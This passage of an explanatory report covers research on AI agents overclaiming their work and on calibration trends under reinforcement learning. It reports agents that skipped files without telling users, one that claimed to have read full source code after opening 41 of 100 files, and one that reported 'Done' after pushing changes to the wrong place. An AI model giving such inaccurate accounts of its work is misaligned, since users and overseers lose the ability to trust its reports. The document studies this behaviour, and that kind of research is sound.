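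Agents make the same kind of false report about simple reading tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some files, and in about four-fifths of those (roughly half of all runs) it didn't tell the user. When agents skipped files without saying so, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they covered every file.

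*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes one security audit in which Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and then told the user it had read the full source code. It reported none of the four planted defects, three of which were in files it had never opened. The agent's own work included a record of the files it had opened, so reporting how many it had read required no difficult judgement about what it knew.

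Other overstatements look more like ordinary overconfidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it classified in agents' reports, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another it told the user that a program should start normally, although its test had never run the program's real services. Both agents had some evidence of success and drew too strong a conclusion from it. A reward for accurate confidence could in principle correct this if the training environment checked the final outcome and the agent had to state how likely success was.

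### Why the trend can't be credited to reinforcement learning

Calibration errors fell while reinforcement learning expanded, but much else changed in the same period. Between o1 and GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI may have changed the pretraining text, the model size, the example answers, the rewards and the amount of reasoning before each answer, and the published scores show only the combined result. For the open-weight models, Müller and colleagues consider training design the most likely reason for the split between developers, but they call this a hypothesis because the developers don't disclose their training set-ups. Researchers can't tell from the released weights which stage of training made the difference.

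Even if reinforcement learning were shown to have lowered a model's calibration error, that would not show that it had made the model less confident. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, ordinary RLVR lowered calibration error while making the model more confident, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Gemini's scores on HLE fit the same pattern. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy of 44% and calibration error of 38 are compatible with at least two training histories. OpenAI could have rewarded accurate confidence directly, or it could have fine-tuned the model on more cautious example answers and then used rewards that ignored confidence.
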